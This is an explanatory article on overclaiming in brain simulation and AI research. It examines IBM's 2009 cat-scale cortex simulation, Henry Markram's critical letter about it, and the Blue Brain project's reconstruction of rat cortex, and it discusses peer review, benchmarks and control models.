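# How scientific communities have checked inflated claims about brain simulations and AI

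## What an overclaim is and how one can be checked

An overclaim is a claim that goes beyond the evidence offered for it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Overclaims occur in every field of research, but some of the best-known disputes about them concern brain simulation and artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists have argued over IBM's cat-scale brain simulation of 2009, the European Human Brain Project and the "uploaded" fruit fly of 2026. In AI, they have argued over claims about solved mathematical problems, test scores and safety. Critics can also overclaim, and the 1973 Lighthill report on British AI research may be an example.

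Overclaiming is a matter of degree. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that scores claims in machine-learning papers from 0 (fully supported by the paper's own results) to 1 (clearly overstated). They observe that overstated claims are rarely outright false. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) shows how one hypothesis can lead to claims of very different strength. Suppose an AI system suggests a mechanism for a disease. Its makers could make three claims, each needing more evidence than the last: that the system proposed something testable, that experiments on certain cell lines supported the mechanism, or that the mechanism is a general principle of the disease.

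An overclaim is a statement that goes beyond its evidence, whereas a false result is an error in the finding itself. A team that cautiously reports a wrong number from a faulty instrument has not overclaimed. A team can overclaim even with a correct number if it concludes more than the number supports, and later evidence may still show that the conclusion was true.

A failed forecast is not necessarily an overclaim either. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it does not happen, they have not claimed too much. But promising the event without good grounds is an overclaim even if the event later happens.

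Fraud is a narrower category than overclaiming. The US Office of Research Integrity defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Intemann (2020), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, argues that hype breaks the norms of communication, and can do so even when the study is sound and nobody intends to mislead. Hype and fraud can overlap, because falsification includes leaving out data so that the record misrepresents the research. Still, exaggeration is far too common for fraud to explain most of it. Medical researchers call reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are "spin", whether or not it is intentional. *Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature* reports that a systematic review found spin in 57% of published clinical trials on average.

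Every general conclusion goes beyond its evidence, so some of this is unavoidable. Intemann's test is whether the exaggeration harms the audience's ability to judge. Experts reading a grant application can discount its optimism, but newspaper readers usually can't do the same with an article.

### The three parts of an announcement

An invented example shows where an announcement can go wrong. A company tests a program on 200 chest X-rays from one hospital, and the program agrees with the hospital's radiologists on 184 of them, or 92%. The company's press release is headlined "AI reads X-rays as well as doctors", and its chief executive adds that hospitals will need no radiologists within five years. The announcement contains a measured result (184 out of 200), a description of that result ("as well as doctors") and a forecast (no radiologists within five years).

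The measured result is invalid if the engineers trained the program on some of the same 200 images, which an outsider could discover only with access to the training data. The words can overstate even a sound result, because 200 images from one hospital reveal little about other patients and machines, and a program that agrees with radiologists will also repeat their mistakes. Any careful reader of the study could notice this. The forecast can be wrong even if the program reads X-rays as well as doctors, because radiologists do other work too. A critic who refutes one part therefore still has to check the other two.

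An overclaim can be implied as well as stated. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* distinguishes the literal claim from the one that a title, figure or press release leads readers to infer. Claims often become stronger between the paper and the public. PRINTEGER, a European project on research integrity, cites a 2014 study of university press releases by Sumner and colleagues. In their sample, 40% of releases gave more direct advice than the journal article, 33% made stronger causal claims, and 36% drew stronger conclusions about humans from animal research. News stories were more likely to exaggerate when the press releases did.

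### Models of neurons and brains

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. Most neurons have dendrites, which are branches that collect incoming signals, and an axon, a branch that carries brief electrical pulses called spikes towards other cells. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. Its strength can change with use, which is one way brains learn.

A point neuron is a model neuron treated as a single unit, without branches. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has one changing quantity, the voltage V:

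τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

Here I is the incoming current, R the electrical resistance, V₀ the resting voltage and τ a constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. Incoming current raises V, and the leak lowers it back towards V₀. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires a spike and V returns to a reset value. Simulating each neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

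A multicompartment neuron is a model neuron divided into many segments that represent its branches. Each segment has its own voltage, and current flows between neighbours, so two signals can meet on a dendrite and alter each other before reaching the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) roughly estimate in *Whole Brain Emulation* that simulating such a neuron can take a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as simulating a point neuron. Nobody yet knows how much of the detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that parts of a dendritic tree can act as small networks, while Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five segments are enough in many situations. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to how closely it resembles a brain.

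A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers completed the first in 1986, for a worm with about 300 neurons, and needed almost 40 more years to complete one for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. These maps leave out much of what a modeller needs. Electron microscopes record the shapes of cells and their points of contact, but very little about the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves. The worm's connectome did not specify which synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it, as a neuroscientist points out in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Modellers have to assume such values or fit them to recordings of activity.

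A simulation is a model that reproduces some chosen features of a system. An emulation reproduces the system's causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would in new situations. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version of the difference. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input, and f the rule that produces the next state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if both follow the same internal rule, apart from how their states are labelled.

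Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may closely imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Familiar questions cannot distinguish the two, so a test of emulation has to use new situations or compare the internal activity. The field has no standard criteria for such a test, or even a fixed definition of "whole brain", and Zanichelli and colleagues chose their own threshold of 90% of the neurons.

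An upload is an emulation made from one particular brain and presented by its makers as carrying over that individual. People often use "uploading" for any whole-brain emulation, which obscures the large step between the two. Sandberg and Bostrom list separate levels of success for a model that shows the full range of a species' typical behaviour and for one that resembles a particular brain more than any other. The second model would have to keep most of that brain's memories and skills. They set aside the question of whether it would also continue the original person, which they consider philosophical.

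### AI models and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. The companies that build them usually decide who may examine them and how closely.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A model with a higher average score is not necessarily better in general. In *Position*, Oh (2026) examined ten public benchmarks and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models lacked at least one property that readers assume, such as a meaningful difference in scores or a lead on most of the tasks.

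Claims about AI systems are either capability claims or safety claims, and the two need different evidence. A capability claim is that a system can do something, and one well-documented success can be strong evidence for it. A safety claim is that a system will not cause a given harm, or that a safeguard works. However many tests succeed, the system or safeguard could still fail in a situation nobody tested.

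### The available checks

Checks differ mostly in what the checkers can get hold of.

| Check | What it can examine | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review before publication | The manuscript and its supplements | Faults in data or code that reviewers do not have; the later press release |
| Prize committee | Submitted or nominated work, often beside its competitors | Claims that the prize rules do not cover |
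| Public criticism by rivals | Everything the announcement discloses | Undisclosed details; how far rivalry colours the criticism |
| Replication | Whether other people get the same result | Whether the words fit the result |
| Control model | Whether a wrong or simpler model gives the same result | Which further details a correct model would need |
| Funder's review | Plans, spending and unpublished progress | Public statements outside the agreed goals; the funder's own stake |
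| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem |
| Outside evaluator | The system itself, within agreed limits | Versions, data and uses beyond those limits |

Peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, covers the widest range of research but is less thorough than many outsiders think. Reviewers seldom have the data or the analysis code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out, and would rarely have time to check them. They can still expose an overclaim by comparing a paper's conclusions with its reported results.

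Replication tests the reported result rather than the claim the headline makes about it. If a second team ran the hypothetical X-ray program on the same 200 images and again counted 184 agreements, that would strengthen confidence in the count without adding support for the headline.

A control model is a deliberately wrong or simpler model, run to see whether it gives the same result as the model under test. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains why brain simulations need one. Suppose a brain model steers a simulated animal body whose software already contains routines for walking and keeping balance. Lifelike walking then proves little about the brain model, because the body can turn almost any signal into steps. As a control, researchers can connect a random signal, or a model of some other animal's brain, to the same body. If the animal still walks,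 the body's software explains the walking. Researchers can run this test without settling what a perfect brain model would contain.

A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Its check of the reasoning is far more reliable than a human reader's. People still have to check whether the formal statement matches the announced claim, whether the theorem is new, and who found it.

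An outside evaluator tests a developer's models or safeguards but is not part of the developer. It can run its own experiments, unlike a reviewer who has only a manuscript. The developer normally sets the terms, so the value of a favourable finding depends partly on how much time the evaluator had, which versions it was given and whether it was free to publish.

### Two kinds of error

A check can pass an overclaim or reject a sound claim. Researchers can easily demonstrate the first error by planting mistakes in manuscripts. In one experiment with a fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger experiment, in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600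 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found three or fewer of the nine errors in each paper.

The second error is harder to measure because rejected work often disappears from view. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, came close to measuring it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by giving 882 papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and a rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance on a second try. Many of the papers were borderline, and because the experiment measured only consistency, it could not show which committee was right.

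Stricter selection would not have made the committees agree more. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that when one committee chose a paper for special presentation, the other committee did not do the same in 88.8% of cases.

Critics can also exaggerate in the opposite direction. Intemann calls inappropriate exaggeration of risks and uncertainties "alarmism". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that language technology researchers make unjustified claims about the limits of the best systems, but that hype is still real and harmful. How much evidence a checker should demand depends partly on the consequences of each error. Wrongly accepting a safety claim may expose people to harm, and wrongly rejecting a capability claim may end useful research or leave people unprepared for what a system can do.

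### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case. The first is what the researchers or the company measured, and the answer has to include the system, the test and the result, without adjectives. The second is what they said about it, in headlines, interviews and forecasts as well as in the paper. It matters who chose the words, since a journalist may have added the strongest ones.

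To assess how a claim was checked, we can ask who could check it, what access they had, and what changed afterwards. A critic who has only a press release may be right about its wording but unable to judge the measurement. Relevant changes include a correction, a new test, different leadership or a loss of funding, though institutions sometimes act on poor criticism and ignore good criticism.

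## IBM's cat-scale brain simulation of 2009

On 18 November 2009, at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, IBM announced that its researchers had simulated a network of model neurons larger than a cat's cerebral cortex. The cortex is the brain's outer sheet and does much of its higher processing. Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, led the project. Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who ran a competing simulation project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM that the announcement was a scam.

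IBM had published most of the relevant facts on the first day. The quarrel was mainly about what to call them.

### What the team ran

In *The cat is out of the bag*, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) describe C2, a program for simulating large networks of cortical neurons. They ran it on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of main memory.

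The first of the two main runs had 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and took about 643 seconds of computing for each simulated second, per hertz of average firing rate. The second had 0.9 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, and took about 83 seconds on the same measure. Computing time depended on the firing rate because C2 updated every neuron at fixed intervals but updated a synapse only when a spike reached it. A network whose neurons fired twice as often therefore took roughly twice as long to simulate.

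The model used point neurons, which Modha (2009) calls "single-compartment, phenomenological neurons" in *Archives for 2009*, a question-and-answer post written with his co-authors and published on the day of the announcement. "Phenomenological" means that the equations imitate how a neuron fires without representing the chemistry behind it. The neurons were still more complex than the simplest kind, because their firing rate adapted to continued input and signals took time to travel along their axons. The synapses reproduced four types of channel found in the cortex and changed strength with use.

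Nobody had mapped all the connections between neurons in a cat's brain, so the team wired the model statistically. Much of the wiring followed averages from the most detailed study then available of circuits in the cat cortex. The model also included the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, but did not yet divide the cortex into areas such as visual and motor cortex or include the long-range connections between them.

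The researchers then fed in a stimulus and watched the activity spread. Modha reports that it moved through the layers in a pattern "remarkably similar" to recordings from real brains, and that in other runs the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. He mentions no control model, such as the same neurons with scrambled wiring, which would have shown whether these patterns depended on the cat data. The stimulus in a film of one run was the IBM logo, and the post includes a warning that the simulator was not learning to recognise it.

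### What "scale" measured

The two models had almost the same number of synapses, although the first had nearly twice as many neurons. The model in the first run had 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 5,485 synapses per neuron. The model in the second had 0.9 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, or 10,000 per neuron. Modha attributes the difference in ratio to different sets of biological measurements.

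Memory limited all of the runs, which "effectively saturate the entire memory capacity" of the machine, according to the paper's abstract. The machine had 144 trillion bytes of memory for 9 trillion synapses, or 16 bytes per synapse, about enough to store two high-precision numbers. The same memory also had to hold everything else in the simulation, including the neurons.

The team's earlier simulations had about the same ratio. The last column of the table is the machine's memory divided by the number of synapses, and the other figures come from Modha.

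| Date and label | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006, 40% of a mouse | 1 TB | 8 million | 52 billion | 19 |
| April 2007, rat | 8 TB | 58 million | 461 billion | 17 |
| March 2009, 1% of a human | 32 TB | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 16 |
| November 2009, cat | 144 TB | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 17 |

(The post gives 8.61 trillion synapses for the largest model, slightly fewer than the paper's 8.87 trillion.)

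The memory grew 144-fold and the number of synapses about 166-fold. The size of the computer determined which animal the team named. With twice the memory, the team could have simulated about twice as many synapses and named a larger animal, without knowing anything more about how that animal sees, moves or learns. None of the models had to do anything that a mouse, rat or cat does.

Counting synapses still made sense for designing hardware, though the count is nearly worthless as a measure of likeness to a cat. The work was part of SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to develop brain-inspired electronics, and DARPA had set its targets in numbers of neurons and synapses. Modha presents the run as equivalent to 1,000 future chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. It helps designers of such chips to know whether a network of that size can run and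 how much communication it needs.

### The paper, the press release and the FAQ

IBM (2009) told the press that its scientists had performed "the first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain" on a scale larger than a cat's cortex, with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. No run had that many synapses. Both figures appear to be the second run's, rounded up by about 11% to powers of ten. This is a small exaggeration, and the paper's subtitle uses the same rounded figures.

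The claim of "near real-time" simulation is harder to defend. At one hertz, the faster run took almost a minute and a half to simulate one second, and the slower run took nearly eleven minutes. The press release gives no speed, but it directs readers to Modha's post for technical details, and there he writes that the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, had already announced "near real-time" simulations at the scale of a rat's cortex, which ran about 10 times slower than real time. The 2009 simulations were at least eight times slower than those, partly because the new model advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond, which made it more precise. The press release still used the phrase "near real-time" and did not mention these speeds or the change in step size.

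The release also opens by announcing progress toward a computer that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition". The word "toward" makes this a statement about a goal, but the sentence puts emulation next to a result that involved no perception or action, and readers could easily take the simulation for an early version of such a computer. The release refers to "sophisticated biological details" but doesn't mention that the neurons were point neurons.

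The post is far more careful. Asked how close the model was to high-level cognition, Modha and his co-authors answer that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese", and that the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". They add that neuroscientists could not yet explain how to wire up a cognitive system. IBM published this accurate account on the same day as the much grander one, but readers saw it only if they followed the link.

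The grander version of the claim spread more widely. TechRadar ran the headline *IBM creates computer that thinks like a cat*. Vu (2009), writing at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had taken part in the work, repeated the "near real-time" claim and the sentence about emulation almost word for word in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. Two years later, Scientific American still ran a graphic titled *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain and All of the Cat Brain* (2011).

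IBM did not write those headlines, and Modha tried to prevent them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he told every journalist who interviewed him that it was not a cat brain but a "cat-SCALE simulation". The correction is accurate, but "scale" here refers only to the number of parts, and most people will assume that a full-scale model resembles the original in other ways too.

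### What the Gordon Bell Prize rewards

The day after the announcement, the paper won a Gordon Bell Prize. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, awards the prize for achievements in high-performance computing. The main prize is for the best performance of a scientific application, and the committee may also give a special award for something else, such as low cost or an innovative technique. Vu reports that the IBM team won the special award, for techniques that brought new levels of performance to a real application.

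The simulation had merit as a piece of supercomputing. Spreading trillions of synapses over 147,456 processors is difficult because every spike has to reach the right synapses on other processors at the right simulated moment, and one overloaded processor holds up the rest. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that the workloads differed by only 0.3% across processors, and called this "pretty impressive".

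The committee did not have to decide whether the network resembled a cat's cortex, so the prize is not evidence that it did. Some people called on the committee to rescind the prize, as if it had judged the simulation to be biologically accurate. The press was also wrong whenever it cited the prize to support a claim about cats.

### Markram's letter

Markram addressed his letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to several science publications. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, dates the letter to 23 November. The GitHub user jbenet (2012) posted a copy with all six numbered points, which mix technical objections with accusations of dishonesty.

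Markram's first point is that the model consists of point neurons, with no branches or detailed ion channels (the pores through which electrical charge enters and leaves a cell), and that its synapses are "totally trivial". This is his best objection, and Modha's description of the neurons confirms most of it. Markram then exaggerates by calling the neuron equation the simplest imaginable, which it was not, and by saying that the model leaves out "99.999% of the brain". He does not explain how he arrived at that number.

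Markram's second point is that such simulations had existed for decades. His group had run them as benchmark tests four years earlier, with tens of millions of point neurons, and he said it could "easily" do a billion. He is right about the history, but IBM's larger run was at least sixteen times the size of his tests, and scaling up by that much is often the hard part of supercomputing. He offered no run of his own to show that it was easy.

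Third, Markram denied that C2 was an advance in simulation technology, and named four existing programs, including NEST, that he said could do the same "immediately". Chandler doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. Later events mostly favour Chandler. A general-purpose simulator could reach this size, as Markram said, but not immediately. In 2013 researchers in Japan and Germany used NEST to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, but only after NEST's developers had reworked how the program stored its network in memory.

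The fourth point contains the letter's best-known line, that the simulation was "light years away from a cat brain" and far less complex than even an ant's. The simulation was indeed far from a cat brain, and Modha had not claimed otherwise in his post. Whether it was less complex than an ant's brain depends on what complexity means, which Markram doesn't explain. Judged by behaviour, nobody else had come close to an ant either. IEEE Spectrum noted that no one had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

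Markram's fifth point asserts that no qualified neuroscientist would agree that the model was close to a cat's brain. None of the outside researchers who commented at the time said it was, although one described it loosely. Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, wrote in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that Modha had announced a program that "simulated a cat brain". He then explained that the model had no sensory inputs, no motor outputs, and no cerebellum or amygdala, structures that help to organise movement and create emotional states.

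Markram's last point is that the project had nothing to do with "reverse engineering", and that Modha had taken the term and the sequence of animals from Markram's Blue Brain project as a publicity stunt. The claim that he copied them for publicity is a guess about his motives. The complaint about the term has some substance, since reverse engineering normally means working out how an existing thing functions, and the IBM model only used some statistics from a brain.

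Alongside these technical criticisms, Markram used words such as "hoax", "scam", "mass deception" and "unethical", and suggested that an ethics committee should have strung Modha up by the toes. Those are accusations of dishonesty, which need a different kind of evidence. A hoax would mean that the run had not happened or that the team had hidden what it ran, and the letter contains no evidence of either. The team had publicly described its neurons as single-compartment five days before Markram complained that they were. His technical case supports a milder charge, that IBM used the name of an animal and the phrase "near real-time" to make a computing result sound like a biological one.

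The defence, as IEEE Spectrum presents it, is that Modha claimed a certain scale and a computing advance, and achieved both. This answers the second and third points reasonably well but not the first, because a press release that promises a simulation "of the brain" with "sophisticated biological details" claims more than scale.

### A competitor as a checker

Markram had obvious reasons to want the announcement discredited. In 2005 IBM and his institute, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, had agreed to simulate brain tissue together on a Blue Gene computer, in a project called Blue Brain. Scientific American reports that relations soured when Modha started a competing project inside IBM. The public also confused the two projects. Mind Hacks' *Media cat and mouse game with brain simulations* (2009) attributes earlier headlines about a simulated mouse brain to Blue Brain, whereas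 Markram blames Modha for the mouse claim in his letter. Blue Brain could suffer by association if the cat simulation came to look ridiculous, but would seem to have lost the race if people believed in it.

Competitors are well placed to check claims because they know the subject and read announcements closely, and their stake in the matter does not make their criticism false. Few people could have explained as quickly as Markram what the IBM model's neurons lacked, because he had run the same kind of simulation on the same family of computers and had done pioneering experiments on the learning rule that the model used.

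Markram's judgement was least reliable where the two projects competed. He treated biological detail, the strength of his own models, as the only thing that could make a simulation worthwhile, and dismissed size, IBM's strength. Sejnowski described the two models as extremes of simplicity and complex realism, and thought something could be learned from each. He also pointed out that Markram's simulations, like IBM's, lacked senses and movement, and that both groups' results looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's behaviour. The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, called Markram's letter a case of "the pot calling the kettle black", since Markram had himself promised an artificial human brain within ten years.

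Chandler was also a competitor, because his department at Boston University was a subcontractor for HP and HRL, IBM's two competitors in the same DARPA programme. He had something to gain from agreeing with Markram but praised IBM's engineering instead, so his praise is more persuasive than the same words from a colleague of Modha's. However, he too judged from the outside and had not run C2.

The most useful parts of Markram's letter are those a reader can confirm without trusting him. Anyone with the paper could see what kind of neurons it used, and at least one person without a stake in either project checked. A blogger at Weird Things read it within a week of the announcement and reported in *ok, so maybe it’s not exactly the cat’s meow…* (2009) that it used three types of neuron connected in loops, took arbitrary signals as input, and included an acknowledgement that the model lacked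 the intricate detail of a real cortex. The post contains mistakes, such as calling the simulation Blue Matter, the name of a separate IBM program for tracing nerve fibres in brain scans. But its main conclusion, that the simulation resembled a cat's brain only in numbers, matches Markram's and does not depend on his authority.

Outsiders could not check the run itself, because that would have required the program and many hours on one of the world's largest computers. Sejnowski suggested having Modha and Markram compare their models directly to find out how much function is lost when neurons are simplified. This would have tested the scientific question behind the dispute, which neither the letter nor the prize could do.

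### The clarification of 2012

The project continued after the dispute. DARPA had awarded IBM and its university partners a further $16.1 million shortly before the announcement, and it continued its support. In November 2012 the team reported a much larger simulation on the Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, which had about 1.5 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory. In *10¹⁴*, Modha (2012) states in a single sentence that the simulation had 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses and ran 1,542 times slower than real time.

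Under the heading "CLARIFICATION", the post then states: "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." The team had simulated a new computer architecture called TrueNorth, whose "neurons" and "synapses" it had deliberately abstracted from biology to suit engineering goals. The same statement appears in the introduction to *10¹⁴*, the technical report by Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), before any results, whereas the plainest disclaimer in 2009 had been a joke about cheese far down a long web page. Neither document mentions Markram, so the link to his letter is only a plausible guess.

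The simulation's size and duration show why the disclaimer was necessary. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the team had simulated the equivalent of about six human brains by neuron count, but roughly one by synapse count. Wong and colleagues cite two textbook estimates for the brain's synapses, 60 trillion and 240 trillion. The two comparisons differ because each model neuron had only about 260 synapses, compared with 5,485 or 10,000 in the 2009 simulations. According to the report, every experiment covered 500 steps of one millisecond, or half a second of simulated time, which took about 13 minutes at the reported speed.

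The clarification only partly succeeded with the press. Popular Science quoted it in *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012), but only after calling the run "the most powerful brain simulation ever". The magazine also wrote that Sequoia had simulated 10 billion neurons, but that was DARPA's long-term target, and the simulation had 53 times as many.

### Later machines and the forecast for 2019

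Later announcements varied in how much they emphasized such counts. In 2013, the K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in randomly connected point neurons. The researchers presented the run as a test of the software and the machine. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, a computer made of brain-inspired chips that supports more than 2 billion artificial neurons, and compared its size with a macaque's brain. The computer has a little over 100 billion synapses, or about 50 per neuron, a small fraction of the number in IBM's cat-scale model.

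The same year, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions prioritized detail over size. They simulated an entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model had the fewest synapses of any simulation described here, fewer even than IBM's "40% of a mouse" from 2006, but it contained much more biological detail than IBM's because it used multicompartment neurons.

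Modha's 2009 forecast relied on the same counts. In his post, he answered "2019" to the question of when human-scale simulations would become possible. A fuller version of the answer says that a near real-time simulation "may become possible" that year, on a computer with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of one exaflop, or a billion billion arithmetic operations per second.

Both requirements follow roughly from the run on Dawn. Modha put the largest model at 4.5% of the human cortex, so a full-size one would be about 22 times larger and need 22 times Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory, or 3.2 petabytes. Dawn performed about half a petaflop and ran 83 times too slowly, so the full-size model would need 0.5 × 22 × 83, or about 910 petaflops (0.9 exaflops). The calculation is sound if a human cortex is equivalent to 22 cat-scale models made of the same point neurons, and if supercomputers kept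 improving at the rate of the previous fifteen years or so.

The second assumption did not hold. In 2019 the world's fastest supercomputer, Summit, reached about 0.15 exaflops on the standard test, and no machine on the public ranking passed one exaflop until Frontier did in 2022. Nobody had run a near real-time simulation at human scale by the end of 2019. Modha had written "may", so the missed date alone does not make the forecast an overclaim. The first assumption is the bigger problem. Meeting the forecast on time would have shown that a computer could hold and update about 200 trillion simple synapses, but not that the result worked like a human cortex.

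Some researchers now compare brain-simulating machines without counting neurons. Senk (2026) describes a benchmark based on a model of the circuitry beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Each machine must first reproduce the statistics of the model's reference activity accurately enough. Researchers then compare its speed and the energy it uses per synaptic event. Because every machine runs the same network, a bigger computer cannot improve its score by adding neurons.

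## Blue Brain and the promise of a human brain within ten years

The Blue Brain Project built detailed computer models of brain tissue from 2005 to 2024. Henry Markram founded it at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL). In July 2009, four months before his angry letter about IBM's cat-scale simulation, he told a TED conference that his team could build a brain within ten years.

### The talk of 2009

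Markram began *Supercomputing the brain's secrets* by describing his mission as "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He said his team had completed a proof of concept on a small part of a rodent's brain and was scaling it up. He closed by telling the audience, "We can do it within 10 years", and said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to talk to them. The NESS (2009), a blog, quoted the closing promise with the words "human brain", where the transcript has only "brain". The difference hardly matters, because Markram had specified the human brain in his opening sentence.

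He had apparently made similar forecasts before. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) quotes him as predicting that the computer would be talking within ten years. Lehrer later admitted to inventing quotations in other work, so the recorded talk is better evidence.

The promise looks weak even on the figures in Markram's talk. He said that simulating one neuron took about as much computing power as a laptop could provide, and that a cortical column (a small module of cortex) needed 10,000 laptops. He also said that the human cortex had about a million columns, so simulating all of it would take about a million times as much computing power as simulating one. Over the previous ten years, the world's fastest supercomputer had become only about 500 times faster. Markram could have gained some computing power by moving to a larger machine, but he would also have needed data on human neurons and their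 connections that nobody had. His statement that "we can do it" was therefore an overclaim in 2009, regardless of what happened later, although he was entitled to hope for a breakthrough.

Outsiders could check little of the work behind Markram's claims. Ten years after Blue Brain began, Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* noted that he had still not published a comprehensive account of its findings in a peer-reviewed journal. By then his vision had won him European funding for a much larger project.

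### Building a piece of rat cortex

The comprehensive account, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), appeared in *Cell* in October 2015. It describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in a region that processes touch from the hind limbs. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. IBM's largest cat-scale run had about 50,000 times as many neurons, but it used point neurons, whereas Markram's team used multicompartment neurons.

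The team started by recording from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living rat cortex and staining them. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify their shapes, and the team could trace 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 types by shape and 11 by firing pattern, which occurred in 207 combinations. To get more variety, they copied the traced neurons with small changes to the angles and lengths of the branches.

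They then distributed up to 13 kinds of ion channel along the branches of each model neuron. A program adjusted the density of the channels until the model reproduced features of real recordings, such as the height and frequency of spikes. The researchers tested the models with stimuli they had not used for the fitting, and kept about 40% of them. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies connectomes and a critic of the project, credited Markram in Scientific American for the realism of his neurons. Seung's main technical objection was to how the team connected them.

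### Peters' rule

No connectome of the tissue existed, so the team had to infer the connections from the neurons' shapes and positions. The usual method relies on Peters' rule, the principle that the number of synapses between two neurons depends on how much the axon of one overlaps with the dendrites of the other. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits* traces the rule to Peters and Feldman's study of fibres that enter the rat visual cortex, and to later researchers who extended the idea to the brain in general. The rule appeals to modellers because it lets them predict connections between neurons traced in separate pieces of tissue.

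In its strictest form, the rule puts a synapse wherever an axon and a dendrite come close enough. The project's own researchers showed that this fails. In *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* (2015), Reimann, King and colleagues found about 600 million such places in the model. Putting a synapse at each one would have made the synapses about 18 times too dense.

A looser form gives every close approach the same chance of becoming a synapse. Reimann and colleagues also tried this by deleting close approaches at random until the density was right, but most of the remaining connections then had only one synapse. In real cortex, about 90% of neuron pairs have no connection and the others share several synapses.

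An equation shows how the total could be right and the pattern wrong. In slightly simplified notation, for a neuron of type a:

Σ S(a,b) · P(a,b) · N(b) = L(a) · D(a), summed over all target types b

L is the length of the neuron's axon and D is the number of synapses per unit of length, so the right side is the number of synapses the axon can form. N is the number of possible target neurons of type b, P is the probability of a connection to each, and S is the number of synapses per connection. In the finished model, an average neuron connected to 255 others with about 4.5 synapses each, for a total of roughly 1,150 synapses. Randomly deleting synapses can give the same total with P too high and S too low, so Reimann and colleagues added a step that removed any connection with too few synapses.

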